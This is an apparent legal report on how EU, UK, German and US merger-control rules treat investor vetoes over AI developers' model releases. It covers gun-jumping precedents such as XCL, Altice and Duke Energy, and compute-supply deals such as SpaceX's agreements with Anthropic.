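In the Notice, the European Commission distinguishes vetoes over a company's commercial strategy from those that protect a minority shareholder's investment. The protective vetoes cover changes to the company's statutes, increases or decreases in its capital, its liquidation, and its sale. An investor therefore does not control an AI developer merely because it can stop the developer from selling itself to a rival.

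Vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments and the appointment of senior management typically confer control. The Commission gives most weight to vetoes over management and the budget, because managers set commercial policy and the budget determines what the company can do and invest in. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* adds vetoes over senior managers' terms of employment. An investor can have control without any say in the day-to-day running of the company.

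Whether two of these vetoes confer control depends heavily on their details. A veto over the business plan may be enough by itself if the plan sets out the company's aims and the measures for reaching them, but not if it contains only general declarations. The importance of an investment veto depends on the size of investment that triggers it. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute. A veto over any contract above $50 million would cover nearly every large training run. A veto over contracts above $9 billion would apply only if the developer committed almost a year's compute spending to one deal, which is much closer to ordinary shareholder protection.

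The part of the Notice most relevant to AI releases covers market-specific rights. A veto over the choice of technology can count toward joint control where technology is a key feature of the business. So can a veto over new product lines in markets with differentiated products and significant innovation. AI developers fit both descriptions because their choice of training methods shapes their products and they compete by releasing new models.

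The Commission does not treat such a veto as always sufficient for control. It says a veto over new product lines "may also be an important element", and it weighs all of an investor's vetoes together. But it accepts that a single veto can be enough, depending on its exact content and its importance to the business. A veto over one product line would matter little at a conglomerate, whereas a veto over new models at a company that sells only AI models affects almost all of its revenue.

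A finding that a minority stake gives control can sometimes help the investor in a later takeover, so lawyers who resist such a finding may be giving up an advantage. Under the Notice, a move from negative to full sole control is not a new merger, so a company that already had negative sole control could buy the rest of the developer without a second EU review. If it had shared control with the founders, buying them out would change joint control into sole control, which counts as a merger.

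### Why an unused veto counts

The Commission needs to show only that an investor could exercise decisive influence, not that it has done so or plans to. A veto affects decisions before anyone invokes it. Suppose a developer could spend $2 billion on a model that would bring in $3 billion, but it expects a 40% chance that its investor will block the release. The expected revenue is then

0.6 × $3 billion = $1.8 billion,

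which is less than the cost. The developer trains something else, and the investor never has to object. An authority that counted only the vetoes actually cast would find none and might conclude, wrongly, that the developer was making its own decisions. A record without vetoes could equally mean that the investor has no interest in interfering, which is why the Commission looks at the right itself.

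The possibility of influence must be effective. The Commission accepts that a casting vote may have little practical relevance if its holder can use it only after several stages of arbitration, or if using it triggers a put option (a right to make someone buy one's shares) that imposes a serious financial burden. By analogy, an investor with a release veto on paper might have no real control if using the veto obliged it to buy out the founders at a very high price.

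### Options and economic dependence

Under the Notice, a call option on a developer's shares, even all of them, does not normally give its holder sole control unless the holder will exercise it in the near future under legally binding agreements. In exceptional circumstances, an option can contribute to a finding of control alongside other facts, and the Commission cites Ford's 1994 acquisition of Hertz as an example. An investor that holds only an option over an AI developer can let it lapse, and while the option is open, the developer's owners can usually run the company as they like. If the investor also has vetoes that last until it decides whether to exercise the option, those vetoes are stronger evidence of control than the option.

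Economic dependence can give a supplier decisive influence over a company, but only in exceptional cases. The Commission looks for very important long-term supply agreements, or credit from a supplier or customer, together with structural links such as shareholdings. In a 1992 case, CCIE/GTE, it found no control because the commercial agreements were temporary. A developer that depends on one company for most of its chips is therefore not necessarily under that company's control.

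Dependence can matter more when the majority owners are passive. If a majority shareholder is only a financial investor and a minority shareholder has the know-how the company needs, the Commission may find that they jointly control the company in practice, even without a written veto. A developer that belonged mostly to venture funds but relied on a cloud provider's engineers, chips and credit might fit this description. Most leading AI developers have technically strong founders and staff, so the comparison is weaker for them.

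### Why control must last

EU merger law covers only lasting changes of control because it exists to examine changes in market structure. If a company controls a rival for six months and then loses control, the two can go back to competing. The ordinary rules on agreements between companies can deal with harm in the meantime. Merger review is also poorly suited to short arrangements, since an authority would spend months predicting the effects of control that might end before the review did.

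A veto attached to shares usually passes this test easily, because shares have no expiry date and the Commission assumes that acquiring them brings lasting change. A veto in a commercial contract passes only if the contract gives its holder control over management and resources similar to what shares would give, and runs for a very long time, ordinarily with no early exit for the company that granted the rights. The Commission accepted eight years in a case about a port business. For management agreements covering the Le Méridien hotels, it accepted 10 to 15 years but not three. A fixed-term agreement can still pass if it is renewable.

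These periods suit hotels and ports better than AI. A three-year veto over releases could cover several generations of models, and in that time a rival might take most of the developer's customers. The Commission could argue that three years is long enough to bring a lasting change of control in a fast-moving market. But the Notice doesn't adjust the required period for the speed of an industry, and the hotel case weighs against that argument. The UK definition of control doesn't expressly require a lasting change, so a shorter veto is more likely to give jurisdiction to the CMA than to the Commission.

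### Four clauses compared

Suppose an investor with its own competing models owns 15% of a developer's voting shares and has no right to appoint directors. The founders hold most of the votes, and the developer earns all its revenue from AI models. Its shareholders' agreement contains one of the four clauses below. The clause lasts ten years, and the developer cannot cancel it. The findings are this report's own analysis, since no known decision applies the tests to such a clause. They concern only control or influence, and each authority would still have to check its other thresholds.

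| Clause | US (HSR control) | EU (decisive influence) | UK (material influence) | Germany (competitively significant influence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over every model release | No | Probably yes, jointly with the founders | Very probably yes | Probably yes |
| Veto only over releases inside the investor's own products | No | Probably not | Probably not, unless the developer depends on those products for sales | Probably not |
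| Duty to consult the investor before release | No | No | Possible if the developer also depends on the investor | Probably not |
| Right to halt a release that fails a named safety test | No | Probably not, if the test is objective | Possible, but unlikely with an objective test | Probably not, if the test is objective |

The answer in the US column is the same throughout because the investor has 15% of the votes and no directors, far short of half of either, and none of the clauses changes that. The investor probably had to notify its original share purchase, though for the same reasons as any competitor buying a large stake.

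A veto over every release gives the investor power over the decision on which the developer's revenue depends. In the EU, the investor could argue that the founders still set the budget, choose the managers and decide what to research. It would not be very persuasive to add that the Notice mentions product lines "to be developed" while this veto applies only to finished models, since the developer has little reason to finish a model it may be unable to sell. The protective vetoes in the Notice concern the company's constitution, capital and existence rather than its products. The investor might still describe a release veto as protection for its money, because a faulty model could ruin the company, but almost any commercial decision can lose money.

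The CMA would have an easier case on the same facts, because it would need to find only a material influence on policy. For a company that sells models, the choice of what to sell and when is clearly policy. Both parts of the German test are probably met, because the investor could use the veto to protect its own models from competition and the veto comes with shares. If the investor had the same veto under a cloud contract and owned no shares, the German case would be much weaker. The EU case would also be weaker, because the Commission would have to show that the contract gave the investor control comparable to a shareholder's.

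An investor that decides only which models go into its own products is acting much like any other customer, because the developer could still launch a rejected model through its own app or another company's cloud. But if the developer had promised to distribute only through the investor, or if 90% of its sales came from the investor's products, a refusal to include a model could have nearly the same effect as a general veto. The CMA would be the most likely of the authorities to find influence in that situation, since it can take financial dependence into account without having to find decisive influence.

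A duty to consult the investor leaves the developer free to release the model anyway, so it does not give the investor decisive influence under EU law, which requires the power to impose or block a strategic decision. The UK test is broader, because an investor can materially influence policy without a formal power to block anything. For example, if the developer needs the investor's next payment to stay in business, its managers may treat advice as an instruction. A promise to consult for 14 days delays a release by two weeks, but a promise to consult until both companies are satisfied is in effect a veto. In Germany, a consultation right could support a finding of competitively significant influence alongside other rights, but a 15% shareholder with only a right to be heard would probably lack such influence.

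Whether the safety clause gives the investor control depends largely on who controls the test. Suppose the contract names a published test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, an independent laboratory runs it, and the developer may release the model once it passes. The developer knows in advance what it has to do, and the investor cannot block a model merely because it threatens the investor's sales. The clause would probably not meet any of the three European tests, although the CMA might still count it if the investor had other ways to influence the developer. A safety purpose does not by itself rule out a finding of control, because these tests concern power rather than motive. Whether that purpose could justify using a veto is a separate question.

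The investor's position is stronger if it runs the test, decides what counts as failure or can take as long as it likes to report the result. It could then delay a competing model while citing safety, and the clause would give it much of the power of a general veto. Models improve quickly, so a test written today may be useless long before a ten-year agreement ends. If the investor alone may choose the replacement, it can also make the test harder whenever a release would hurt its business. The developer could avoid this by letting an independent body choose the new test and keeping the old one in force until that body decides.

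## What may a buyer approve before merger review ends?

While authorities review the purchase of an AI developer, the buyer may usually stop the developer from selling itself to someone else or taking on heavy debt, but usually may not decide which products the developer sells, when it launches them or what it charges. US and EU law both make this distinction, but they define violations differently, and EU fines can be far larger.

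The cases that come closest to a veto over an AI model's release concern oil wells, software discounts, hogs and a mobile phone campaign.

### The two US prohibitions

A buyer breaks the HSR Act if it takes beneficial ownership of the target before the waiting period ends. The government's complaint against the oil producers XCL, Verdun and EP Energy, published in the Federal Register (2025), lists practical signs that beneficial ownership has passed. One sign is that the buyer controls the target's ordinary-course decisions, meaning the routine ones it makes to run its business. Others are that the buyer takes on or rejects contracts for the target, obtains its competitively sensitive information, or shares in its gains and losses. The government weighs these signs case by case, so lawyers can easily disagree about whether a particular covenant transfers beneficial ownership.

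Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits separate companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Two companies that have signed a merger agreement are still separate, so if they compete, they must keep competing until the deal closes, according to Snell & Wilmer's *FTC Imposes Rarely Seen Gun-Jumping Penalty*.

The HSR Act's prohibition can end before section 1's. Suppose the US waiting period for an AI merger ends after two months, but the companies have to wait another seven months for the European Commission. From the third month, the HSR Act no longer prevents the buyer from approving the developer's prices, but section 1 and EU law still do if the two companies sell competing models.

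The HSR Act and section 1 of the Sherman Act also reach different buyers. A buyer with no competing products faces little risk under section 1, but it can violate the HSR Act by taking over the target's decisions before review ends, even if neither that control nor the merger harms anyone. Only the government can sue over an HSR Act violation. Customers and rivals harmed by an illegal agreement can also sue under the Sherman Act, for three times their losses.

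### What a US violation costs

The maximum penalty under the HSR Act is $53,088 for each day of violation, and each company can owe it separately. The government normally raises the maximum for inflation every January, but the 2025 figure still applies in 2026. The White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that a lapse in government funding left the office without the October 2025 price data it needed.

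Suppose a company agrees to buy an AI developer for $30 billion and gets a veto over its model releases on the day of signing. The waiting period ends 180 days later, and the veto lasts throughout. Each company then faces a maximum of

180 × $53,088 = $9,555,840,

or about $19.1 million for the two of them. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the purchase price. If delaying a single model would win the buyer $150 million in extra sales, the daily penalty alone would not put it off. The government can also ask a court to take away illegally earned profits, as the law firm Mintz (2024) notes, and companies that are waiting for merger approval have reason not to antagonise the agency reviewing the deal.

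### XCL, Verdun and EP Energy

The most detailed recent US case began on 26 July 2021, when Verdun Oil agreed to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. Verdun had the same management as XCL Resources, which would pay for and take over EP's operations in Utah. XCL and EP were two of the four significant oil producers in Utah's Uinta Basin, and Verdun and EP both produced oil in the Eagle Ford area of Texas. The companies reported the deal to the antitrust agencies, as the HSR Act required, but the purchase agreement gave the buyers control over much of EP's business from the day of signing.

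EP needed the buyers' approval to begin any operation expected to cost more than $250,000, with no exception for routine spending. It also needed approval for most work on the wells it was developing. The buyers could refuse at their sole discretion. According to the complaint, $250,000 is a low figure in the oil business, so the clause covered expenses such as drilling supplies and rig contracts. EP's staff also asked permission for smaller purchases, such as gauges, and submitted proposals to hire field workers.

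These rights were deliberate. XCL's executives wrote during the negotiations that the deposit more than covered the potential damage from 60 days of delayed production, and that they were "unable to move off this point".

On the afternoon of the signing, an EP executive emailed XCL asking it to confirm that EP should stop all planned fracking until closing. Fracking, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid, is one of the steps before a well can produce. The executive warned that EP had already sold more oil than it would now be able to deliver, and that XCL was accepting the consequences. XCL confirmed, and its employees then began supervising EP's well designs and choice of suppliers. EP resumed drilling around 17 August, after the companies realised that the FTC would investigate the merger.

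The stoppage contributed to shortages at EP in September and October 2021, when oil prices were already high. The purchase agreement made the buyers liable for these shortages, so XCL covered EP's deliveries with its own oil or oil it bought on the market. To do that, XCL needed to know what EP had promised each customer and at what price, and EP gave it this information. EP's customers soon began asking XCL how much oil EP would deliver the following month. In Texas, Verdun noticed that some of EP's contracts were priced below the market and told EP to raise the prices in the next round, which EP did.

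EP meanwhile sent the buyers a daily report on its drilling and production, along with customer contracts, forecasts and site designs. The recipients included the chief executive of both XCL and Verdun and people in charge of sales. A Verdun employee used figures from the data room, the online archive EP had set up for bidders to examine the business, to suggest what EP should charge. Nobody had restricted who could see the information or what they could do with it.

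The companies amended their agreement on 27 October 2021 so that EP could again run its business without approval. The drilling halt had lasted only about three weeks, but the government counted 94 days of violation because EP still needed approval for its plans and spending after drilling resumed. The FTC allowed the merger in March 2022 on condition that the companies sell EP's Utah operations to another producer.

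In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay a penalty of $5,684,377, half from XCL and Verdun together and half from EP. The FTC called it a record for gun-jumping, though it was only slightly more than the $5.67 million Gemstar and TV Guide paid in 2003. EP's half was about 58% of its maximum penalty at the daily rate then in force, $51,744. The government reduced the penalty partly because the companies were willing to settle. EP's share matters for AI developers because a target that accepts an unlawful covenant is liable along with the company that demanded it.

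### What the XCL judgment forbids and allows

For ten years, the settlement restricts the three companies' conduct in future notifiable mergers. Until the waiting period ends, they may not require one party to get the other's approval for ordinary-course activities or expenses, including planned capital spending. They also may not agree to "delay or suspend ordinary-course sales or development efforts". These rules apply whether or not the merging companies compete.

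The merging parties may still agree that the target will keep operating in the ordinary course of business and will not do anything that would cause a material adverse change in the value of what the buyer is acquiring. The government called such covenants customary because they stop a target from wasting assets before the buyer takes over.

The case is weaker authority than its detail suggests. The companies settled without admitting anything, so no court has found that the government's allegations were true or that the alleged conduct transferred beneficial ownership. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), which approved the settlement in February, considered only whether it was in the public interest, a question on which judges defer to the government. The judgment binds only these three companies. The complaint also alleged a production halt,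 price coordination and almost unlimited access to information, so it is hard to know whether the government would have sued over the approval rights alone.

### Earlier US cases

Older settlements suggest that it might have. They, too, involved approval of routine decisions, in several industries and on a smaller scale.

Computer Associates agreed in 1999 to buy Platinum Technology, a rival software company. Until the deal closed, Platinum needed Computer Associates' approval to give customers discounts of more than 20%, and Computer Associates reviewed Platinum's proposed contracts. The Justice Department sued under both the HSR Act and the Sherman Act, and Computer Associates settled in 2002 for a $638,000 penalty.

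Qualcomm's purchase of Flarion, a developer of wireless technology, is closer to an AI deal because Flarion's value lay in its inventions and engineers. Under their 2005 merger agreement, Flarion needed Qualcomm's consent to license its technology, make routine proposals to customers and hire people. The companies paid $1.8 million in 2006. An AI developer that needed a buyer's consent to offer its models to a new customer would be in much the same position.

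A developer can risk a penalty by asking a buyer for permission it does not need, even if the buyer always agrees. Smithfield Foods, a pork producer, agreed in 2006 to acquire Premium Standard Farms. Premium Standard then asked for Smithfield's consent to three multi-year contracts to buy hogs from farmers, and Smithfield approved all three. The Justice Department alleged that Premium Standard had stopped using its own judgment about a routine part of its business, and the companies paid $900,000 in 2010.

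The Flakeboard case shows why authorities want buyers to leave the target alone until review ends. Flakeboard agreed in January 2014 to buy several mills from SierraPine, a competing maker of wood panels. During the waiting period, SierraPine closed one of the mills, in Springfield, Oregon, and the two companies directed the mill's customers to Flakeboard. They abandoned the merger that autumn after the Justice Department raised concerns, but by then many of the closed mill's customers had gone. The companies paid $3.8 million in penalties, and Flakeboard gave up another $1.15 million in profits.

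In 2024, the venue manager Legends Hospitality paid a $3.5 million penalty over its purchase of ASM Global. Legends had won a contract to run an arena in California but agreed, before the waiting period ended, to let ASM run it instead.

The US agencies do not seem to have brought a case about early control in 2026, but they sought much larger HSR penalties for other violations. In July, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech agreed to pay $12 million for failing to report Edwards' purchase of JC Medical, a heart valve developer. Edwards paid $115 million for JC Medical and then put $25 million into non-voting shares of Genesis, the seller. According to Mondaq's *FTC Secures Record USD12 Million Penalty For HSR Avoidance*, the agencies treated the second payment as part of the price, which took the deal over the $119.5 million reporting threshold. An Edwards email described the structure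 as "below the threshold! Intentional". In August, the investment firm KKR agreed to pay $250 million over allegations that it had withheld documents and failed to report some deals, according to Law360's *KKR To Pay 'Record' $250M To End DOJ Merger Notice Suit*.

Neither case changes the distinction between protecting a target and running it. But the Edwards settlement matters to strategic investors, who often combine a purchase with non-voting shares or other side payments. There, the agencies added the payments together when the documents treated them as one deal.

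### Altice and PT Portugal

EU law imposes two separate duties on the companies in a large merger. They must notify the European Commission before carrying out the merger, and they must not carry it out until the Commission has cleared it (the standstill obligation). A buyer that takes control before notifying breaches both duties.

The telecoms group Altice, which already owned two smaller Portuguese telecoms companies, agreed in December 2014 to buy their competitor PT Portugal for €7.4 billion. It notified the European Commission of the deal in February 2015, and the Commission cleared it that April on condition that Altice sold the two smaller companies. In 2018 the Commission fined Altice €124.5 million because the purchase agreement had allowed it to exercise decisive influence over PT Portugal from the day of signing, and because it had in some cases done so.

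PT Portugal needed Altice's consent to appoint or dismiss senior managers, change its prices and standard terms for customers, and enter into, change or end a wide range of contracts. In 2021, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's findings that these vetoes went beyond what was needed to prevent material changes to PT Portugal's business and preserve the value of Altice's investment, according to JD Supra.

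The judges did not rule out all vetoes on these subjects. A buyer can have a good reason to stop a target from dismissing the few people its value depends on, or from signing a burdensome ten-year contract. But Altice's vetoes covered many nonessential managers, any change in pricing policy, and contracts small enough to be routine for a national telephone company. An AI developer could therefore promise not to dismiss its chief scientist without the buyer's consent, but extending that promise to every team leader would give the buyer a veto like Altice's.

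Altice also interfered in practice. It told PT Portugal how to run a marketing campaign for mobile phone services, and it received detailed commercial information without a confidentiality agreement to limit its use. This conduct strengthened the Commission's case, but the Commission could have won without it. *European Court of Justice Confirms Altice's Gun-Jumping Violation* (LexBlog, 2023) says that an unused veto can also amount to gun-jumping. In the US cases, the government generally had evidence that the parties had both signed the covenant and acted on it. An excessive veto that the buyer never uses is therefore riskier in the EU than in the US.

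The original fines were €62.25 million for each breach. Altice complained that the Commission was punishing it twice for the same conduct, but both courts accepted separate fines because the duties are separate. The General Court cut the fine for late notification by 10%, partly because Altice had told the Commission about the deal before signing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took off about another €3.1 million, as Engel, Kuhn and Liu (2023), in *Gun-Jumping in M&A*, report. The final amount was

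€62,250,000 + €52,912,500 = €115,162,500,

or about 1.6% of the purchase price. The XCL penalty was about 0.4% of the price of EP Energy. The gap could be much wider for the largest technology companies, because the EU maximum is 10% of the group's worldwide turnover. For a buyer with annual sales of $300 billion, that would be $30 billion, against $9.6 million for the 180-day US violation in the earlier example.

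### The Ernst & Young limit

Under EU law, some steps taken before a merger is cleared do not count as gun-jumping. In November 2013 the Danish accounting firm KPMG Denmark agreed to merge with Ernst & Young's Danish business. The merger agreement required KPMG Denmark to leave KPMG's international network, and the firm gave notice the same day. The Danish competition authority later decided that the firm had started to carry out the merger before clearance. The notice was hard to reverse, and it could affect the market immediately because clients who wanted an auditor from the KPMG network had reason to look elsewhere.

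The Court of Justice rejected this reasoning in 2018. It held that a company breaks the standstill obligation only through steps that contribute to a lasting change in control of the target. Houthoff's *Confirmation of double fining and strict standard for standstill obligation* (2021) compares this rule with the Altice judgment. Ernst & Young gained no new power over KPMG Denmark from the notice. The notice's effect on the market did not matter, because the obligation concerns control. If the companies had coordinated in a way that harmed competition without transferring control, the authority could have used the ordinary rules on agreements between companies.

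The two judgments can be reconciled because Altice's vetoes gave it power over PT Portugal, whereas KPMG Denmark's notice gave Ernst & Young no power over KPMG Denmark. Under EU law, a veto in a stand-alone commercial contract may be too short-lived to amount to control. Altice's covenants would last only a few months, but that was no defence because its vetoes were the first stage of a purchase meant to be permanent.

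Suppose an AI developer agrees to merge with a cloud provider and, on signing, gives notice that it will stop selling its models through a rival cloud. The notice is probably not gun-jumping in the EU under the Ernst & Young judgment, although it might break the rules on anticompetitive agreements. If the cloud provider instead received a veto over all the developer's distribution contracts, the case would resemble Altice. In the United States, the Flakeboard settlement makes even the notice risky, particularly if the developer's customers move to the cloud provider.

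### Vivendi and decisions about content

A pending EU case may bring the law closer to decisions about what an AI model does. In July 2025, the Commission charged the French media group Vivendi with taking over Lagardère, a publisher and broadcaster, before it had approval. The Commission sent further charges in 2026 with what it called significant new evidence, according to Euronext's *Vivendi hit with additional EU antitrust charges over Lagardere deal* (2026). The charges are not a finding of guilt, and Vivendi can still contest them.

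Clifford Chance's *EU General Court upholds European Commission sweeping demand for messages in Vivendi* (2026) describes an investigation into informal influence, apparently focused in large part on editorial decisions, programme scheduling and hiring. The firm advises buyers that there is no set list of decisions that amount to decisive influence, and that much depends on the industry. A magazine's choice of cover is both editorial and commercial, and an AI developer's choices about what a model will refuse to do and when it is ready to launch are comparable. If the Commission fines Vivendi for influence over editorial matters, lawyers will find it harder to argue that only control over prices, budgets and managers counts.

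Vivendi challenged the Commission's demand for the messages. The General Court upheld the demand, and Vivendi said it would appeal. Even with a perfectly drafted merger agreement, a company buying an AI developer could get into difficulty if its executives had been texting the developer's founders about the next launch.

### Five covenants in the purchase of an AI developer

Suppose a company that sells its own AI models has agreed to buy a developer for $30 billion. The US and EU reviews will take nine months, and the developer normally releases a new model every three months. The buyer proposes five covenants for the period before closing. No authority is known to have ruled on the last three in an AI merger, so their classification is based on analogy.

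| Covenant | Assessment | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer will not sell itself to anyone else | Likely lawful | Customary covenants allowed in the XCL judgment |
| It needs consent for unusual debt | Likely lawful | The same, if the limit is well above routine borrowing |
| It needs consent for each model release | Likely unlawful | XCL's approval of wells, Altice's approval of prices and contracts |
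| It needs consent to change its safety thresholds | Doubtful | None is close |
| It must delay a launch if the buyer says so | Likely unlawful | XCL's drilling halt, Flakeboard's closed mill |

A buyer may require the developer not to sell itself to anyone else before merger review ends. Without this covenant, the buyer could spend nine months on the review and then lose the developer to someone else. The covenant does not affect which models the developer trains or sells. It could cause trouble if it defined "sale" broadly enough to include ordinary licences, because the developer would then need the buyer's permission for routine business.

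Requiring the buyer's consent to unusual debt is an ordinary way to protect the price, but it is hard to decide what counts as unusual. XCL's $250,000 limit was about 0.017% of the price of EP Energy, and the same percentage of $30 billion is about $5.2 million. A developer that spends $500 million a month on computing would spend that in less than eight hours. The definition of debt matters as much as the limit, because developers may pay for chips with loans and long leases. If every lease counts, the buyer can decide how much computing capacity the developer gets, and therefore which models it can train. A covenant that exempts borrowing in line with the developer's existing budget would avoid this.

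If the buyer had to consent to each model release, a competitor would control three launches before the review ended, because the developer releases a model every three months. Those releases are how the developer makes money. In the United States, this consent right resembles XCL's power to approve EP's wells, and section 1 of the Sherman Act would also apply because the companies compete. In the EU, a veto over every release probably gives the buyer decisive influence, and under the Altice judgment the buyer could break the law without ever using the veto.

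The buyer's best argument is that some releases are not routine. A developer that has always kept its models on its own servers might decide, during the review, to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its best one, so that anyone could run it. The developer could never take them back, and the buyer would lose much of what it had agreed to pay for. A covenant requiring the buyer's approval for only that decision has a fair chance of being lawful, for the same reason that a buyer can forbid the sale of a target's most valuable assets. The argument would not support a covenant that also covered ordinary upgrades.

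**Consent to safety thresholds.** A safety threshold here is a test result above which the developer will not release a model, or will release it only with extra safeguards. A developer that promises to keep following the safety policy it had at signing is agreeing to continue in the ordinary course of business. A requirement that it get the buyer's consent before weakening the policy is harder to classify. The buyer can argue that a careless release might leave it with lawsuits or a brand customers no longer trust, and that it needs protection against this as much as against reckless borrowing. But developers revise these policies as models improve, so a veto over changes could also block an ordinary update and delay the model that depended on it.

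A covenant that let the buyer set the thresholds would probably be unlawful, because it would amount to a veto over releases. Proskauer's *FTC Focus* (2025) advises companies that need controls to preserve a target's value to keep them narrow and document the reasons. A narrower covenant might require the buyer's consent only for changes that weaken a named safeguard, exempt changes required by law, and treat silence after a deadline as consent. These limits would improve the buyer's case but would not guarantee that it succeeds.

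**An order to delay a launch** is the clearest of the five. XCL told a competitor to stop developing its product, and the resulting judgment specifically forbids agreements of that kind. Phrasing the order as a request would make little difference if the developer complied, since Smithfield never gave Premium Standard an order either. The developer may still postpone a launch for its own reasons, such as a failed internal test or an engineering delay. It would be wise to record those reasons before talking to the buyer, because a delay that benefits a competitor could raise questions later.

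A buyer that gives up vetoes over the developer's releases can still protect itself through the merger contract. It can make closing conditional on there being no material adverse change in the developer's business, or have the developer confirm that it has followed its safety policy and pay compensation if it has not. These terms reduce the buyer's losses from a bad release without letting it decide whether the release happens. The protection is imperfect, because money does not undo the publication of a dangerous model, and a material adverse change is hard to prove in court.

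### Rights that existed before the merger agreement

A strategic investor often has rights over the developer long before it agrees to buy the whole company. An investor that obtained a veto over releases in 2024 and signed a merger agreement in 2026 could argue that the merger agreement gave it nothing new. The government's explanation of the XCL settlement leaves only a little room for this argument. It warns that agreements transferring some signs of beneficial ownership, even if common in an industry, may violate the HSR Act when companies enter into them "while the buyer intends to acquire the asset".

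Under that wording, an investor that wanted only a minority stake when it negotiated its veto is in a better position than one that negotiated the veto alongside a call option, like the one in SpaceX's arrangement with Cursor. The option is evidence that the investor was already considering a purchase. The same reasoning can apply to a supply contract with no veto. The Justice Department used it in 2017 against Duke Energy, which had taken over a power plant's output while waiting to buy the plant.

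## When does supplying compute transfer control?

A company that rents computers to an AI developer does not usually gain control of the developer under merger law, because the developer still decides which models to build and sell. The supplier can gain control if it has also agreed to buy the developer and takes over its output, profits and daily decisions before the merger review ends. The closest US precedent is the 2017 settlement over Duke Energy's purchase of a power plant.

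### Duke Energy and the Osprey plant

In August 2014 Duke agreed to buy the Osprey Energy Center, a gas-fired plant in Florida, for about $166 million. The seller, Calpine, competed with Duke in wholesale electricity. As part of the deal, the companies signed a tolling agreement, under which a customer pays a power plant's owner to use the plant, supplies the fuel and takes the electricity. The agreement took effect on 1 October, four months before Duke notified the antitrust agencies.

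According to the government's complaint, published in the Federal Register (2017), Duke then made every competitively significant decision at Osprey. It bought the gas, arranged delivery, and told the staff each day how much power to generate each hour. Calpine's role shrank to operating the machinery. Duke paid Calpine a fixed monthly fee plus a small sum for operating costs, and kept the electricity. If the gas for a unit of electricity cost $30 and the electricity's price rose from $40 to $50, Duke's margin would double and Calpine would earn nothing extra.

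The government alleged that Duke had beneficial ownership because it both controlled the plant's operations and bore the market risk. But tolling agreements commonly have both features, and the government accepted that such an agreement does not necessarily transfer beneficial ownership. Duke's agreement differed because it was tied to the purchase of the plant. Duke had told regulators that it had no reason to sign the agreement except to acquire the plant. It had also insisted on a right to leave without penalty if the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected the acquisition.

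The agreement was meant to help Duke in FERC's review, which checks how much buying a power plant would increase market concentration. Once the agreement was in force, Duke could argue that it "already controls" Osprey, so buying the plant would not increase concentration. The Justice Department later used that argument as evidence against Duke.

The violation lasted 150 days, until the agencies ended the waiting period on 27 February 2015. At the daily rate then in force, the maximum penalty was

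150 × $16,000 = $2,400,000.

Duke paid $600,000, an amount that partly reflected its willingness to settle. NS Energy reported that Duke admitted no wrongdoing, and no court tested the government's theory at trial. The government did not sue Calpine. The agencies had let the purchase go ahead four weeks after Duke notified them of it, so the violation did not depend on the acquisition being harmful.

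### From electricity to compute

The facts that mattered at Osprey have counterparts in a compute agreement.

| | Osprey | Ordinary compute agreement | Agreement closer to Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what runs? | Duke, hour by hour | The developer | The supplier chooses which models the developer trains and serves |
| Who bears gain and loss? | Duke | The developer, which pays for capacity | The supplier pays the developer a fixed fee and keeps the revenue from its models |
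| Does the contract make sense without a merger? | No, by Duke's own account | Yes, because the developer needs capacity | The supplier would not have signed without a plan to buy the developer |
| Who can end it? | Duke, without penalty, if FERC rejected the purchase | Depends on the contract | The supplier, if the merger fails |

The analogy fails for most compute agreements because Duke took the plant's output, whereas a compute supplier sells the developer an input. If anything, the developer is in Duke's position, because it decides what runs in the data centre, pays a set fee and bears the risk that customers will not pay enough for the results. Read literally, the precedent would raise the question of whether the developer had acquired the data centre. It usually has not, since it needs the capacity anyway and does not plan to buy the building.

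A supplier gets closer to Duke's position if the contract also covers what the developer produces. Suppose a cloud provider has agreed to buy a developer. Until the deal closes, the provider supplies all the chips, pays the developer $200 million a month, decides which models to train and keeps everything customers pay. The developer's engineers would then run training jobs much as Calpine's staff ran the turbines, and the government would have a strong case.

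Real contracts may contain weaker versions of these terms. A share of the developer's revenue gives the supplier part of the gain, and a right to decide which of the developer's jobs run first when chips are short gives it some say over operations. Without a planned purchase, even both together would be hard to call beneficial ownership. SpaceX's compute agreement with Cursor included an option to buy the company, so it is closer to Osprey in this respect than SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic are.

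### SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. SpaceX had spare capacity because Grok's user base had never grown large enough to use it, an analyst told Axios. Anthropic soon added capacity in the newer Colossus 2.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 1 June before the company's stock market listing, shows that Anthropic would get about 325,000 GPUs for its $1.25 billion a month, with lower fees in May and June 2026. Either company could use the 90-day exit only after the first three months. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total for the full term, but the agreements guaranteed only about six months.

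In a post quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026), Musk called SpaceX's deal with Anthropic a 180-day lease and said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

The companies enlarged the deal several times between May and October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes Anthropic's registration statement, which puts its spending at up to $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, the fee will be about $3.1 billion a month, roughly two and a half times the earlier figure. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026), neither company can cancel until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. After those dates, either can cancel with 90 days' written notice,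 so the full $120.5 billion is not guaranteed.

SpaceX supplies Anthropic and competes with it, but apparently has not invested in it. SpaceX's filing describes Anthropic only as a customer, and published accounts of Anthropic's filing mention no shares held by SpaceX. On that evidence, SpaceX has acquired nothing that the HSR Act covers. The agreements also look little like Osprey, because Anthropic keeps its models and data, decides what to run, and clearly needs the capacity.

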